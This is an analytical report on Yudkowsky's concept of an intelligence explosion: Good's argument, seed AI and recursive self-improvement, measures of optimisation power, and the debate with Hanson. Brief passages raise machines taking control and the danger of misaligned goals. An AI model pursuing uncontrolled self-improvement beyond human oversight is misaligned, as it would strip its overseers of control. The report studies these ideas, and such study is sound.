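# The intelligence explosion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's sense: what it means and whether it is possible

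## Where the term comes from and what Yudkowsky means by it

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a process in which a machine intelligence works on improving its own thinking and gets fast, consistent returns over an extended period. Each gain in ability makes the machine better at finding the next. Yudkowsky holds that neither biological evolution nor human civilisation has ever been such a process.

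### Good's argument

The phrase predates Yudkowsky's use of it and comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, added a mechanism by pointing out that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one. He called what would follow an "explosion".

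The best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into three sentences, which come apart roughly as follows:

- Definition: An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
- Premise 1: People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
- Premise 2: Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
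- Intermediate conclusion: An ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
- Premise 3 (unstated): The better machine can repeat the step, and so can its successors, without the gains dying away.
- Conclusion: There would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The intermediate conclusion is fairly secure. If humans managed to build a machine that is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless that work is already at some upper limit. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machines might never become more than fantastically useful assistants, but he thought it "odds on" that no such limit exists.

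Premise 3 is much weaker. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but nothing in his definition supports the word. Without a further premise, he has shown only that the first machine could have a better successor. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor had improved on the one before, the improvements would never stop, but together they would never add up to more than twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this thesis as a statement of the key issue. Given the thesis, the rest is mathematical induction. As Yampolskiy (2015) summarises it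 in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, if one AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, then enough repetitions of the step lead to superintelligence.

Good was bolder about dates. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. His confidence came partly from a view about costs. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. His forecasts were wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

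### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Good began with a machine already far more intelligent than any human. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky became interested in a machine that starts well below that level and improves itself, which he called a seed AI. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long, half-finished design document from September 1998, had the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". A year later, in a mailing list message titled *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term and explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the overall architecture. It uses its intelligence to redesign itself, then uses the greater intelligence it has gained to do so again. He expected this cycle to continue until the AI had either exhausted the available hardware or become intelligent enough to make new hardware quickly by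 nanotechnology, building machinery molecule by molecule.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the loop in more detail by tracing what causes each part of the AI. At the start, the human programmers cause everything in it. Once the AI has improved one of its own components, it is part of the cause of that component. Any later improvement to the AI, whoever makes it, then also improves a cause of the component, and the AI may be able to improve the component again. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, this second round will be slight, and a third may not follow.

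A seed AI gains nothing from rewriting itself until it has some general intelligence, so Yudkowsky did not present the approach as a shortcut. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort of building one, self-improvement 10 percent, and making the AI "Friendly", his word for having benevolent goals, the remaining 10 percent. He also described how the division of labour between the AI and its programmers might shift. At first, the AI contributes no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design. Later it can improve a handful of its components. Then it does a significant share of the work, though nearly all the progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. After that, it makes the same kind of improvements as they do, only fewer or worse. It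 then reaches parity with the programmers, goes on to lead development, and finally can continue to progress without them.

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a machine could improve itself this far because, if people can write an AI with human-level general intelligence, then human-level intelligence is enough to improve an AI's source code. He thought only "biological chauvinism" would lead someone to deny that the AI could do the same. But a research community would have written that AI over decades, and one human-level machine matches only one member of that community. Yudkowsky later stated a version of this objection, attributing the general view to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-equivalent AI does not change that. The chauvinism argument therefore shows that an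 AI could take part in its own improvement, but not that its share would ever be large enough to matter.

A seed AI improves itself differently from an ordinary learning program. A spam filter or a chess program that gets better with practice changes its stored knowledge, but its learning procedure stays the same. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, called such processes weakly self-improving, even if the knowledge they gain makes further knowledge easier to acquire, as scientific knowledge does. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also change the part of the system that makes the improvements. This is recursive self-improvement, and Yampolskiy sums up the requirement by saying that the system must get "better at getting better".

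A program can improve itself without meeting that requirement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes it would find nothing left to improve. The figures are illustrative. The gains run out because the program only gets faster at searching for the same kinds of improvement, and it soon exhausts them.

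Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. Yampolskiy excludes a system that only buys more memory, because the purchase does not make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes an AI that earns money for extra server time, because the AI has increased its problem-solving ability and can use the increase to improve itself further. Yudkowsky's definition suits the question better, because an explosion depends on whether an AI can use its ability to gain more ability, through hardware as well as code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term far more broadly, to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. Recursive self-improvement in that sense is no longer hypothetical, and an intelligence explosion is only one of its possible outcomes.

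On the overview page of his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced through 2002 "completely obsolete", and he no longer considers the theory in *Levels of Organization* useful for building an AI. But he kept the contrast between an improver that stays fixed and one that itself improves. In 2013 he was still arguing that although the gains from agriculture, science and computers had compounded, people had never been able to use them to make their brains larger or their neurons faster.

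### Three schools of the singularity

By the mid-2000s, "singularity" had become the popular word for all this, and it covered several incompatible ideas. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much more ambitious strong claim.

| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
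| Event Horizon (the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who coined "Singularity") | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology. Technology that produces greater intelligence closes the loop, and the result is positive feedback. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. |

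The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. That forecast contradicts the Event Horizon, which rules out forecasts. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, because once machine minds do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curve no longer applies.

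Yudkowsky does not spell out the conflict between the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Saying that the ascent will continue to superintelligence predicts something about minds smarter than our own, which the Event Horizon says we cannot do. His 2013 paper indicates that he would defend the prediction by arguing that we can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was, but they could foresee that it would win.

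Within the third school, the gap between the core claim and the strong claim is the same as in Good's argument. The core claim is that a loop exists, but the loop can still die out if each improvement leads on average to fewer than one further improvement. The strong claim is that this average, Yudkowsky's factor k, is above one. Yudkowsky added that the ascent need not follow a smooth exponential.

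### A definition by returns

The definition on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, requires "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period on the work a machine intelligence invests in its own cognitive powers. It doesn't mention chain reactions or ultraintelligent machines. The stereotypical route is for the machine to rewrite its own software, but seizing the internet's computing power would also count, as would solving protein folding and using the solution to build molecular computers. The 2013 paper similarly treats it as an open question whether a system can get sustained returns by reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improving cognition.

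The improvement must be "consistent" to count as an explosion. A single large jump, after which the machine finds nothing more to improve, does not qualify, and neither does an optimiser that gains 20 percent and then 3 percent. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves "intelligence" loosely defined. He compares the situation to that of early scientists asking why fire is hot, who did better to point at the bright stuff coming out of the burning sticks than to begin with a definition based on phlogiston, a mistaken theory of fire. When he wants a more exact notion, he uses optimisation power, the ability to steer the future into outcomes that rank high in some ordering.

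Yudkowsky insists at the start of the 2013 paper that an intelligence explosion is different from growth in the wider economy. His example is Hanson's model of an economy with emulated human brains, in which owners can freely convert computers into workers as skilled as people. Hanson calculated that such an economy would double in size within months. But every worker in the model has human-level intelligence, so output could grow very quickly without any increase in intelligence. Hanson did not try to represent an agent smarter than any existing human, or ask whether it could invent something smarter still.

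The same confusion appears in newer work. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, several recent models of AI research measure AI by its computational efficiency, which in effect means how many human-level researchers a given stock of chips can run. More efficient AI gives more researchers, who find more efficiencies. The essay calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". It may serve as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to work on intelligence, but it does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

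### Possible, likely, fast, dangerous

People who argue about the intelligence explosion are often arguing about different claims, including that it is possible, that it is likely, that it would be fast, and that it would be dangerous. This report is about whether it is possible, meaning that no law of mathematics or physics forbids it and that some machine could sustain it. Likelihood, speed and danger are discussed only where they bear on that question.

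How likely an intelligence explosion is depends on more than the returns. Governments might monitor computing and stop the process, the world economy might collapse first, or the designers might build an AI that prefers not to improve itself as fast as it can. Yudkowsky asks readers to set these factors aside at first and consider an agent trying to improve itself as fast as possible under present conditions. He wants to avoid a circular argument in which someone says it doesn't matter whether an explosion is possible because monitoring will prevent one, then says it doesn't matter if monitoring fails because an explosion is impossible.

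The claim that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous depends on further premises about goals. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the intelligence explosion as one of five theses. The others are that a very capable mind can have almost any goals, that most goals give it reason to acquire matter and energy, that human values are complicated, and that a goal system which gets them nearly right can still lose almost everything of value. Someone who accepted the explosion thesis but rejected the idea that capable minds can have almost any goals might look forward to an explosion. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a very rapid ascent is not necessarily a bad thing "nor inevitably a good one". I. J. Good had also left the question open. In his famous remark, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent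 machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. When Yudkowsky quoted the passage in 2013, he stopped just before this proviso.

Speed is harder to separate, because the definition already contains the word "fast". LessWrong's wiki distinguishes a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff" only by how quickly the process reaches its physical limits, and the 2013 paper requires growth that seems fast relative to human experience. This loose standard excludes a machine that needs a century for each round of improvement, even if its returns are perfectly consistent. A machine that completed its ascent in a few years or over a weekend would qualify.

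## What an optimisation process is and how its power is measured

An optimisation process reliably reaches outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be very unlikely by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a vehicle. Someone who tried one random arrangement every Planck interval, an extremely short unit of time, would not have made even a cart after many lifetimes of the universe. Most of the arrangements that do run are worse cars. For example, randomly rearranging the parts of the Corolla's air conditioner would almost always stop it working.

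Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a Corolla's atoms would make a working car. Its designers found one of them, though not the best, since some other arrangement would be faster, safer and cheaper to run. Creationists make a similar calculation when they argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. The calculation is right for random arrangements, but it leaves out natural selection, which keeps helpful mutations and builds on them for billions of years.

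Yudkowsky counts both natural selection and human thought as optimisation processes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls that in 2002 he still thought mainly about how they differ, in that evolution is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while people can look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without either thinking or evolving. He looked for what the three had in common and settled on the idea of a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

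Under this description, an optimisation process need not have a goal in the ordinary sense. Natural selection has none, but it produces DNA that ranks far higher in fitness than a random string would. An engineer produces designs that rank high in human preferences. Neither fitness nor human preference gives a perfectly consistent ordering. One gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and Yudkowsky does not count cycling through them as optimisation. He also prefers "optimisation process" to "optimiser" because the work often has no single author, as with a nuclear power plant, which takes several crews, an economy and a history of science.

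### Counting the bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns this into a number. The measure needs an ordering of the outcomes from worse to better, and a way to compare the sizes of different parts of the space of outcomes. If the possible outcomes are finite in number, counting them is enough:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

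Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the process can hit a target half the size. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that contains about one in a million of the possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the target is a quarter of the possibilities, which is 2 bits.

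Sorting a small pack of cards shows how the measure works. Ten cards numbered 1 to 10 have 10! = 3,628,800 possible arrangements, and only one is in ascending order. If that arrangement ranks highest, a person who sorts the cards exerts log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits, of optimisation power. The measure also covers partial success. Suppose arrangements are ranked by how many cards are in their proper places, and the person leaves two cards swapped. There are 45 arrangements with exactly one swapped pair, and only the perfect one is better, so 46 arrangements are at least as good. The power is then log₂ (3,628,800 ÷ 46), or about 16.3 bits, which is 5.5 bits less than for a perfect sort.

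Counting outcomes works if they are all equally likely to begin with. If they aren't, the share of outcomes is replaced by the probability that a result at least this good would occur if nobody had tried to bring it about. Yudkowsky describes the number of bits as a measure of how surprised an observer would be if they believed that no optimisation process was at work. A surprisingly good outcome is therefore evidence of an optimisation process. A reader of the 2008 post sensibly added that if every optimiser in the area were known to reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

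Optimisation does not break the second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder can never decrease. An optimiser can reduce disorder in the things that matter to its preference ordering by increasing it in things that don't. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives and whose position nobody knows. Forcing the switch into the safe position removes one bit of disorder from it, and that bit must go somewhere else, perhaps into space as a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about.

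### From optimisation to intelligence

Yudkowsky does not equate intelligence with a number of bits. His definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and Yudkowsky builds it up in the 2013 paper in three steps:

1. Optimisation: Deep Blue could steer a chessboard into positions that counted as wins, while Kasparov was trying to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection also qualifies, because of the fitness of the organisms it produces.
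2. Across domains: Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could only play chess.
3. Efficiently: Natural selection works across domains too, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But human engineers are much faster and need far less computation to find a design.

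Without the third step, the definition would count wealth as intelligence. Hanson raised this problem in 2008, noting that money and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a person who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates and can then achieve far more without having become any cleverer. Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system. Some such correction is necessary because a simple sorting method and repeated random shuffling both score 21.8 bits for putting ten cards in order. The sorting method needs at most 45 comparisons, while random shuffling takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

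*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes several other researchers who had already proposed parts of this definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which leaves out the resources used. Kurzweil's definition mentions limited resources but not breadth. The AI pioneers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum came closest to the idea of a small target when they wrote about rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space.

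The division by resources is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's definition. Hanson objected that a single figure for "resources" is too crude, and that it would be better to measure how output changes with each input separately, as economists do. Taken literally, the division would also make a chess program on a phone far more intelligent than a slightly stronger one on a supercomputer. The division fits badly with the intelligence explosion too. If an AI doubled its hardware and its optimisation power rose by only half, its efficiency, and so its intelligence by this definition, would fall, yet Yudkowsky counts buying server time as self-improvement. An explosion depends on how much a system can achieve and how widely, and efficiency matters mainly because it reduces the resources needed for the next gain.

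Yudkowsky warns against relying on the definition here. In the 2013 paper, he writes that he made it up for his other work on machine intelligence and that it may not suit the intelligence explosion, partly because hardly anything in the historical record corresponds to the size of the target that a search hits. He thinks it is enough to point at intelligence, the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", as one can point at fire. If a machine could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, it would hardly matter whether anyone called it intelligent. He treats "self-improvement" the same way. If a program worked on its own code for a week and could then build nanotechnology, any definition under which it had not improved itself would be wrong.

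This is a reasonable position, but it means that Yudkowsky cannot use the definition to prove that an explosion is possible, and that a fault in the definition would not show that one is impossible.

### Flint's physical definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from physical systems instead of outcomes. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the broad set the "basin of attraction".

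One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly changes the guess to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program corrects it over the next steps and still reaches the square root of two. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Similarly, if a team of builders is working in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, and someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

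Many systems fail this test. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they will all probably come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that receives a small push stays in its new orbit instead of returning to its old one. Yudkowsky also contrasts billiards with Deep Blue's foreseeable win, because nobody can normally predict where the balls will stop without working through all the collisions.

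Yudkowsky's definition measures how improbable the result is, while Flint's measures how much disturbance the process can withstand. Flint treats the optimiser and the thing it works on as one system, and uses "duality" to mean how far the two can be told apart. A robot that moves a vase, for example, is easy to separate from the vase. He uses "retargetability" to mean whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells could make it take the vase somewhere else. Because Flint's definition refers only to states and how they change, it can apply to systems without minds, including patterns in Conway's Game of Life.

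### Four test cases

Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak optimising system. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone nudges it, but it would not get there if someone turned it into a cube. Adding a robot built to move the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot.

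The score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on what would have happened by default. If the ball were equally likely to stop anywhere in a valley 1,024 metres across, reaching the lowest metre would score 10 bits. If the default includes gravity, the ball was always going to reach the bottom, so the score is zero. Yudkowsky would probably choose zero. He says we don't need to suppose that a coin that always lands heads wants to, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description. The same reasoning applies to a ball that always rolls down.

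The AI researcher Daniel Filan proposed the bottle cap as a problem for definitions of optimisation. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and water molecules have many more possible arrangements if they can also be outside. A half-litre bottle holds about 10²⁵ molecules. If each was equally likely to be inside or outside, keeping them all inside would score about 10²⁵ bits, far more than any chess computer. Yudkowsky avoids this absurd result only by adding the condition that no simpler description will do. "A rigid object that blocks the opening" is a simpler description of the cap. Flint's definition excludes the cap directly, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

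A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and many trees that lose their trunk will sprout another. Flint therefore counts a tree as a robust optimising system, but he finds no part of it that does the optimising. The DNA can do nothing without the cells, and the cells depend on the rest of the tree. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Yudkowsky would point to natural selection as the optimiser and the tree as its product. The two accounts are compatible, since natural selection explains how trees came to grow like this and Flint is describing the growth of one tree. But Yudkowsky's view of the history of life depends on separating the process that optimises from the things it produces, and the tree shows that this isn't always possible.

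A room with a heater and a thermostat also meets Flint's definition, as long as the power is on. It returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and turning the dial gives it a new target. If the room would otherwise be equally likely to have any temperature from 0 to 32 degrees, keeping it within a chosen one-degree band takes 5 bits of optimisation. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the thermostat. The mechanism is simple, but someone who doesn't know the weather or who will open the window can still predict tomorrow's temperature from the dial.

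I would not try to settle the thermostat's status, because little depends on it.

A thermostat with 5 bits of optimisation power can run for decades without that power increasing. Optimisation processes are common, but an intelligence explosion would need one that increased its own power across many domains.

### Choosing the ordering and the space

The bottle cap and the ball show how far the number of bits depends on the observer's choices, including the choice of ordering. Hanson commented on *Optimization* that almost any behaviour could count as optimising some set of preferences. If a coin lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would count as having exerted 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky replies that a claim about preferences is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Stating a preference for one particular sequence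 takes 30 bits, as many as stating the sequence itself, so it explains nothing. By contrast, a preference inferred from past behaviour can predict what the system will do next. This answers Hanson's objection fairly well, and Hanson observed that the problem seldom arises in practice.

An ordering also doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is nearly as bad as the worst, but the score is the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring how far each outcome is above the worst one. This fails because anyone can make the score as low as they like by adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

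The choice of space causes more trouble. If the possible arrangements of the ten cards include whether each card lies face up or face down, there are 2¹⁰ times as many, and a person who ends up with a sorted, face-up pack scores 31.8 bits instead of 21.8. The extra 10 bits are undeserved if the cards were face up all along. Using the default probability removes them, but someone then has to choose the default. A reader of the 2023 review gave the example of picking up a bottle of water, which is trivial if the bottle is within reach and extraordinarily hard if it has to be made from a uniform soup of particles. In this reader's view, finding the right default amounts to working out how hard each task is, which the measure was supposed to show.

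Another participant in that discussion replied that the measure is meant to depend on the observer's beliefs, because it measures surprise. Critics answered that an observer who knew everything would then never find an optimiser. I think the critics are right that this makes bits a poor candidate for a basic physical quantity.

 

Bits from different domains are also hard to compare. Sorting a full pack of 52 cards takes about 226 bits, while picking out the one useful drug among a million candidate molecules takes 20, but this doesn't mean that the card sorter is more intelligent. One reader argued that finding the top of a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the measure to capture effort, which depends on who is searching. If a task took no optimisation power once a method for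 it was known, then playing checkers would take none, because a program can now play it perfectly. He suggested a separate and more complicated notion of "impressiveness" for what people find hard.

If we accept that reply, we can keep the measure but can't use it to rank achievements in different fields. Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures can't be calculated for most real problems, and treats the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate. It is still useful for comparing a system with its earlier versions, as long as the tasks, ordering and default stay the same. The idea of an intelligence explosion requires only that kind of comparison, over a wide enough range of tasks.

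### Speed and intelligence

Faster computers alone might explain a steep rise in a system's performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If their whole virtual world speeds up with them, they notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside soon cannot follow what is happening, and may eventually see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has taken place if neither group experiences one.

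The idea of optimisation gives a partial answer. For Yudkowsky's purposes, extra speed counts if it produces better outcomes. Minds that live faster inside a sealed computer do not steer anything outside it. But if an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, although Hutter suspects there is a limit to what it can do with a given amount of information.

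In some domains extra speed eventually stops helping. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and no amount of computing improves on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though finding it by searching every line to the end is far beyond any practical computer. Hutter supposes that perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, and that at each time t before 1 the best program has an intelligence of t, so the score rises steadily but never passes 1. Measuring intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, where I is the original score, makes the same programs' scores go to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, and that the infinity would not correspond to a real explosion.

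Yudkowsky's measure in bits also has a ceiling in any finite task. Sorting ten cards can yield at most 21.8 bits, however intelligent the sorter is. An intelligence explosion would therefore have to involve tasks with far more room for improvement, and the real world has many more of those than chess does. Hutter leaves open how far intelligence can rise above the human level. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason to think humans are near the top of the scale.

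## Why Yudkowsky thinks it would be unlike anything before

Natural selection has been improving organisms for almost four billion years, and people have been improving their tools for as long as there have been people. Both processes build on their earlier gains. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI would still be something new, because it would also improve the thing that does the improving. He set out the argument in June 2008, in a blog post now titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", and defended it against Hanson later that year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the post and the exchange. The argument goes roughly as follows:

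1. Natural selection improves organisms, but organisms hardly ever change how natural selection works.
2. Human brains improve science and technology, but science and technology have hardly changed how human brains work.
3. Natural selection and human brains have done almost all the optimising on Earth.
4. So almost all the optimising on Earth has come from processes that their own products leave alone.
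5. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no part that does the optimising and stays as it is.
6. If a process improves itself through its products, its power grows along a very different curve from that of a process that stays the same.
7. So the past growth of life and of the economy is a poor guide to how such an AI would grow.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen. Yudkowsky says that an AI too weak to improve itself significantly would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also describes the argument as reasoning by analogy, which he trusts only for qualitative predictions.

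### The cat and natural selection

Yudkowsky calls the things that a process optimises the object level, and the process itself the meta level. Before humans, cats and butterflies were on the object level and natural selection was on the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than natural selection. Natural selection mostly consists of copying with errors, shuffling genes and keeping whatever reproduces best, while a description of a whole cat would have to cover its eyes, immune system and brain. The cat is the result of billions of years of optimisation, but natural selection started by accident.

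A cat's brain also optimises in a small way, since a cat learns where to find mice. But this knowledge disappears when the cat dies, so cats don't build up better hunting methods over generations. Yudkowsky therefore calls animal brains "pieces but not players" in the history of optimisation.

Evolution produces new organisms through the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, even when earlier organisms made the new ones possible. Neurons, for example, may have made large moving bodies possible by letting one end of an animal signal to the other, but they didn't change that cycle. Yudkowsky borrows a term from programming and calls natural selection a "protected interpreter" that runs in the background. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and it stays the same however much those programs change. The protected level of an optimiser is the part that does the optimising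 and that its products don't rewrite.

Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is in the same position. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, but the scientists who make them have the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers.

A self-redesigning AI would still have some fixed parts, such as the machine code its processor runs and, ultimately, the laws of physics. These would limit what the AI could do, but they don't search for better designs, so Yudkowsky does not count them as a protected level that does the optimising.

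### Two breaks in the history of optimisation

Yudkowsky holds that for billions of years nothing in the universe optimised anything. A star that burned for longer than its neighbours did not pass that trait on to other stars. Improbable patterns could arise only by luck, so one with 40 bits of optimisation would have taken about a trillion tries to appear.

The first molecule that could copy itself changed this. Yudkowsky supposes that such a molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. A randomly sampled pattern would then be ten billion times more likely to be that molecule. But the copying errors mattered far more, because some faulty copies were better at copying themselves. These became common, and errors in their own copies led to further improvements.

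This search was the important part, and the amount of material was only a measure of its progress. Replacing several tons of the early replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have removed almost all of life's mass but advanced its evolution by billions of years.

Human thought was the second break, after the beginning of life. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. A graph of the order created per unit of time would therefore jump at both breaks. Yudkowsky compares the arrival of self-improving AI only to the beginning of life.

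Hanson agreed with this history, apart from suspecting that life began before the Earth did. He disagreed about what it implies.

### Cells, DNA, sex, writing and science

Premises 1 and 2 contain the word "hardly" because Yudkowsky grants several exceptions. When Hanson and Yudkowsky went over the major events in the history of life and civilisation, Yudkowsky judged each by whether it had changed the optimiser or only its products:

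| Innovation | Effect | Did it change the optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Genes inside one boundary survive or die together and keep the benefit of the chemicals they make. | "A matter of taste", since the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection stays the same. |
| DNA | One molecule stores information while others do the chemical work. Copying becomes more accurate, so a species can maintain more information. | Yes, through the more accurate copying. |
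| Sex | Offspring combine genes from two parents, which adds new steps to the cycle. | Yes. This is his standard example. |
| Bodies with specialised cells | Evolution can explore a huge new range of designs. | Not particularly. |
| Farming | The land supports about a hundred times as many people, and surplus food supports specialists. | Indirectly, by adding more brains. |
| Writing and science | People can pass on their skills and learn better ways to think. | Yes, but only shallowly. |

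Yudkowsky thinks the exceptions support the rule because they were so few and so simple. A good programmer would think of separating stored information from moving machinery, or randomly recombining parts, in the first ten minutes. Yet biologists organise histories of life around such events. If a handful of crude changes to the optimiser had such large effects, an AI that kept deliberately changing itself might achieve far more.

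Such changes could be rare even if they were easy to make and useful, because natural selection cannot favour a change for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. A change dies out unless it helps its carriers within the next generation or two. So the benefit of sex to later evolution can't by itself explain how sex arose. A designer who can look ahead can choose a change for its long-term benefits.

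Writing and science are closer to what a self-improving AI would do, since people invented them partly to think better. But Yudkowsky points out that the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, did not automatically start thinking that way. No training can turn an average person into Einstein, although the genetic differences between them are minor. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain contributes much more than the methods people teach it.

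No clear test separates a change to the optimiser from a very fruitful change to its products. Yudkowsky suggests that DNA might count as a change to the optimiser because it opened up so many new designs, then jokes that his abstractions are "already breaking down". By that standard, bodies with specialised cells should count too. He also accepts that an innovation can transform life without altering how selection works. So the exceptions show only that a change to the optimiser can have large effects, not that such changes usually matter more than others.

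### Optimisation put in and products out

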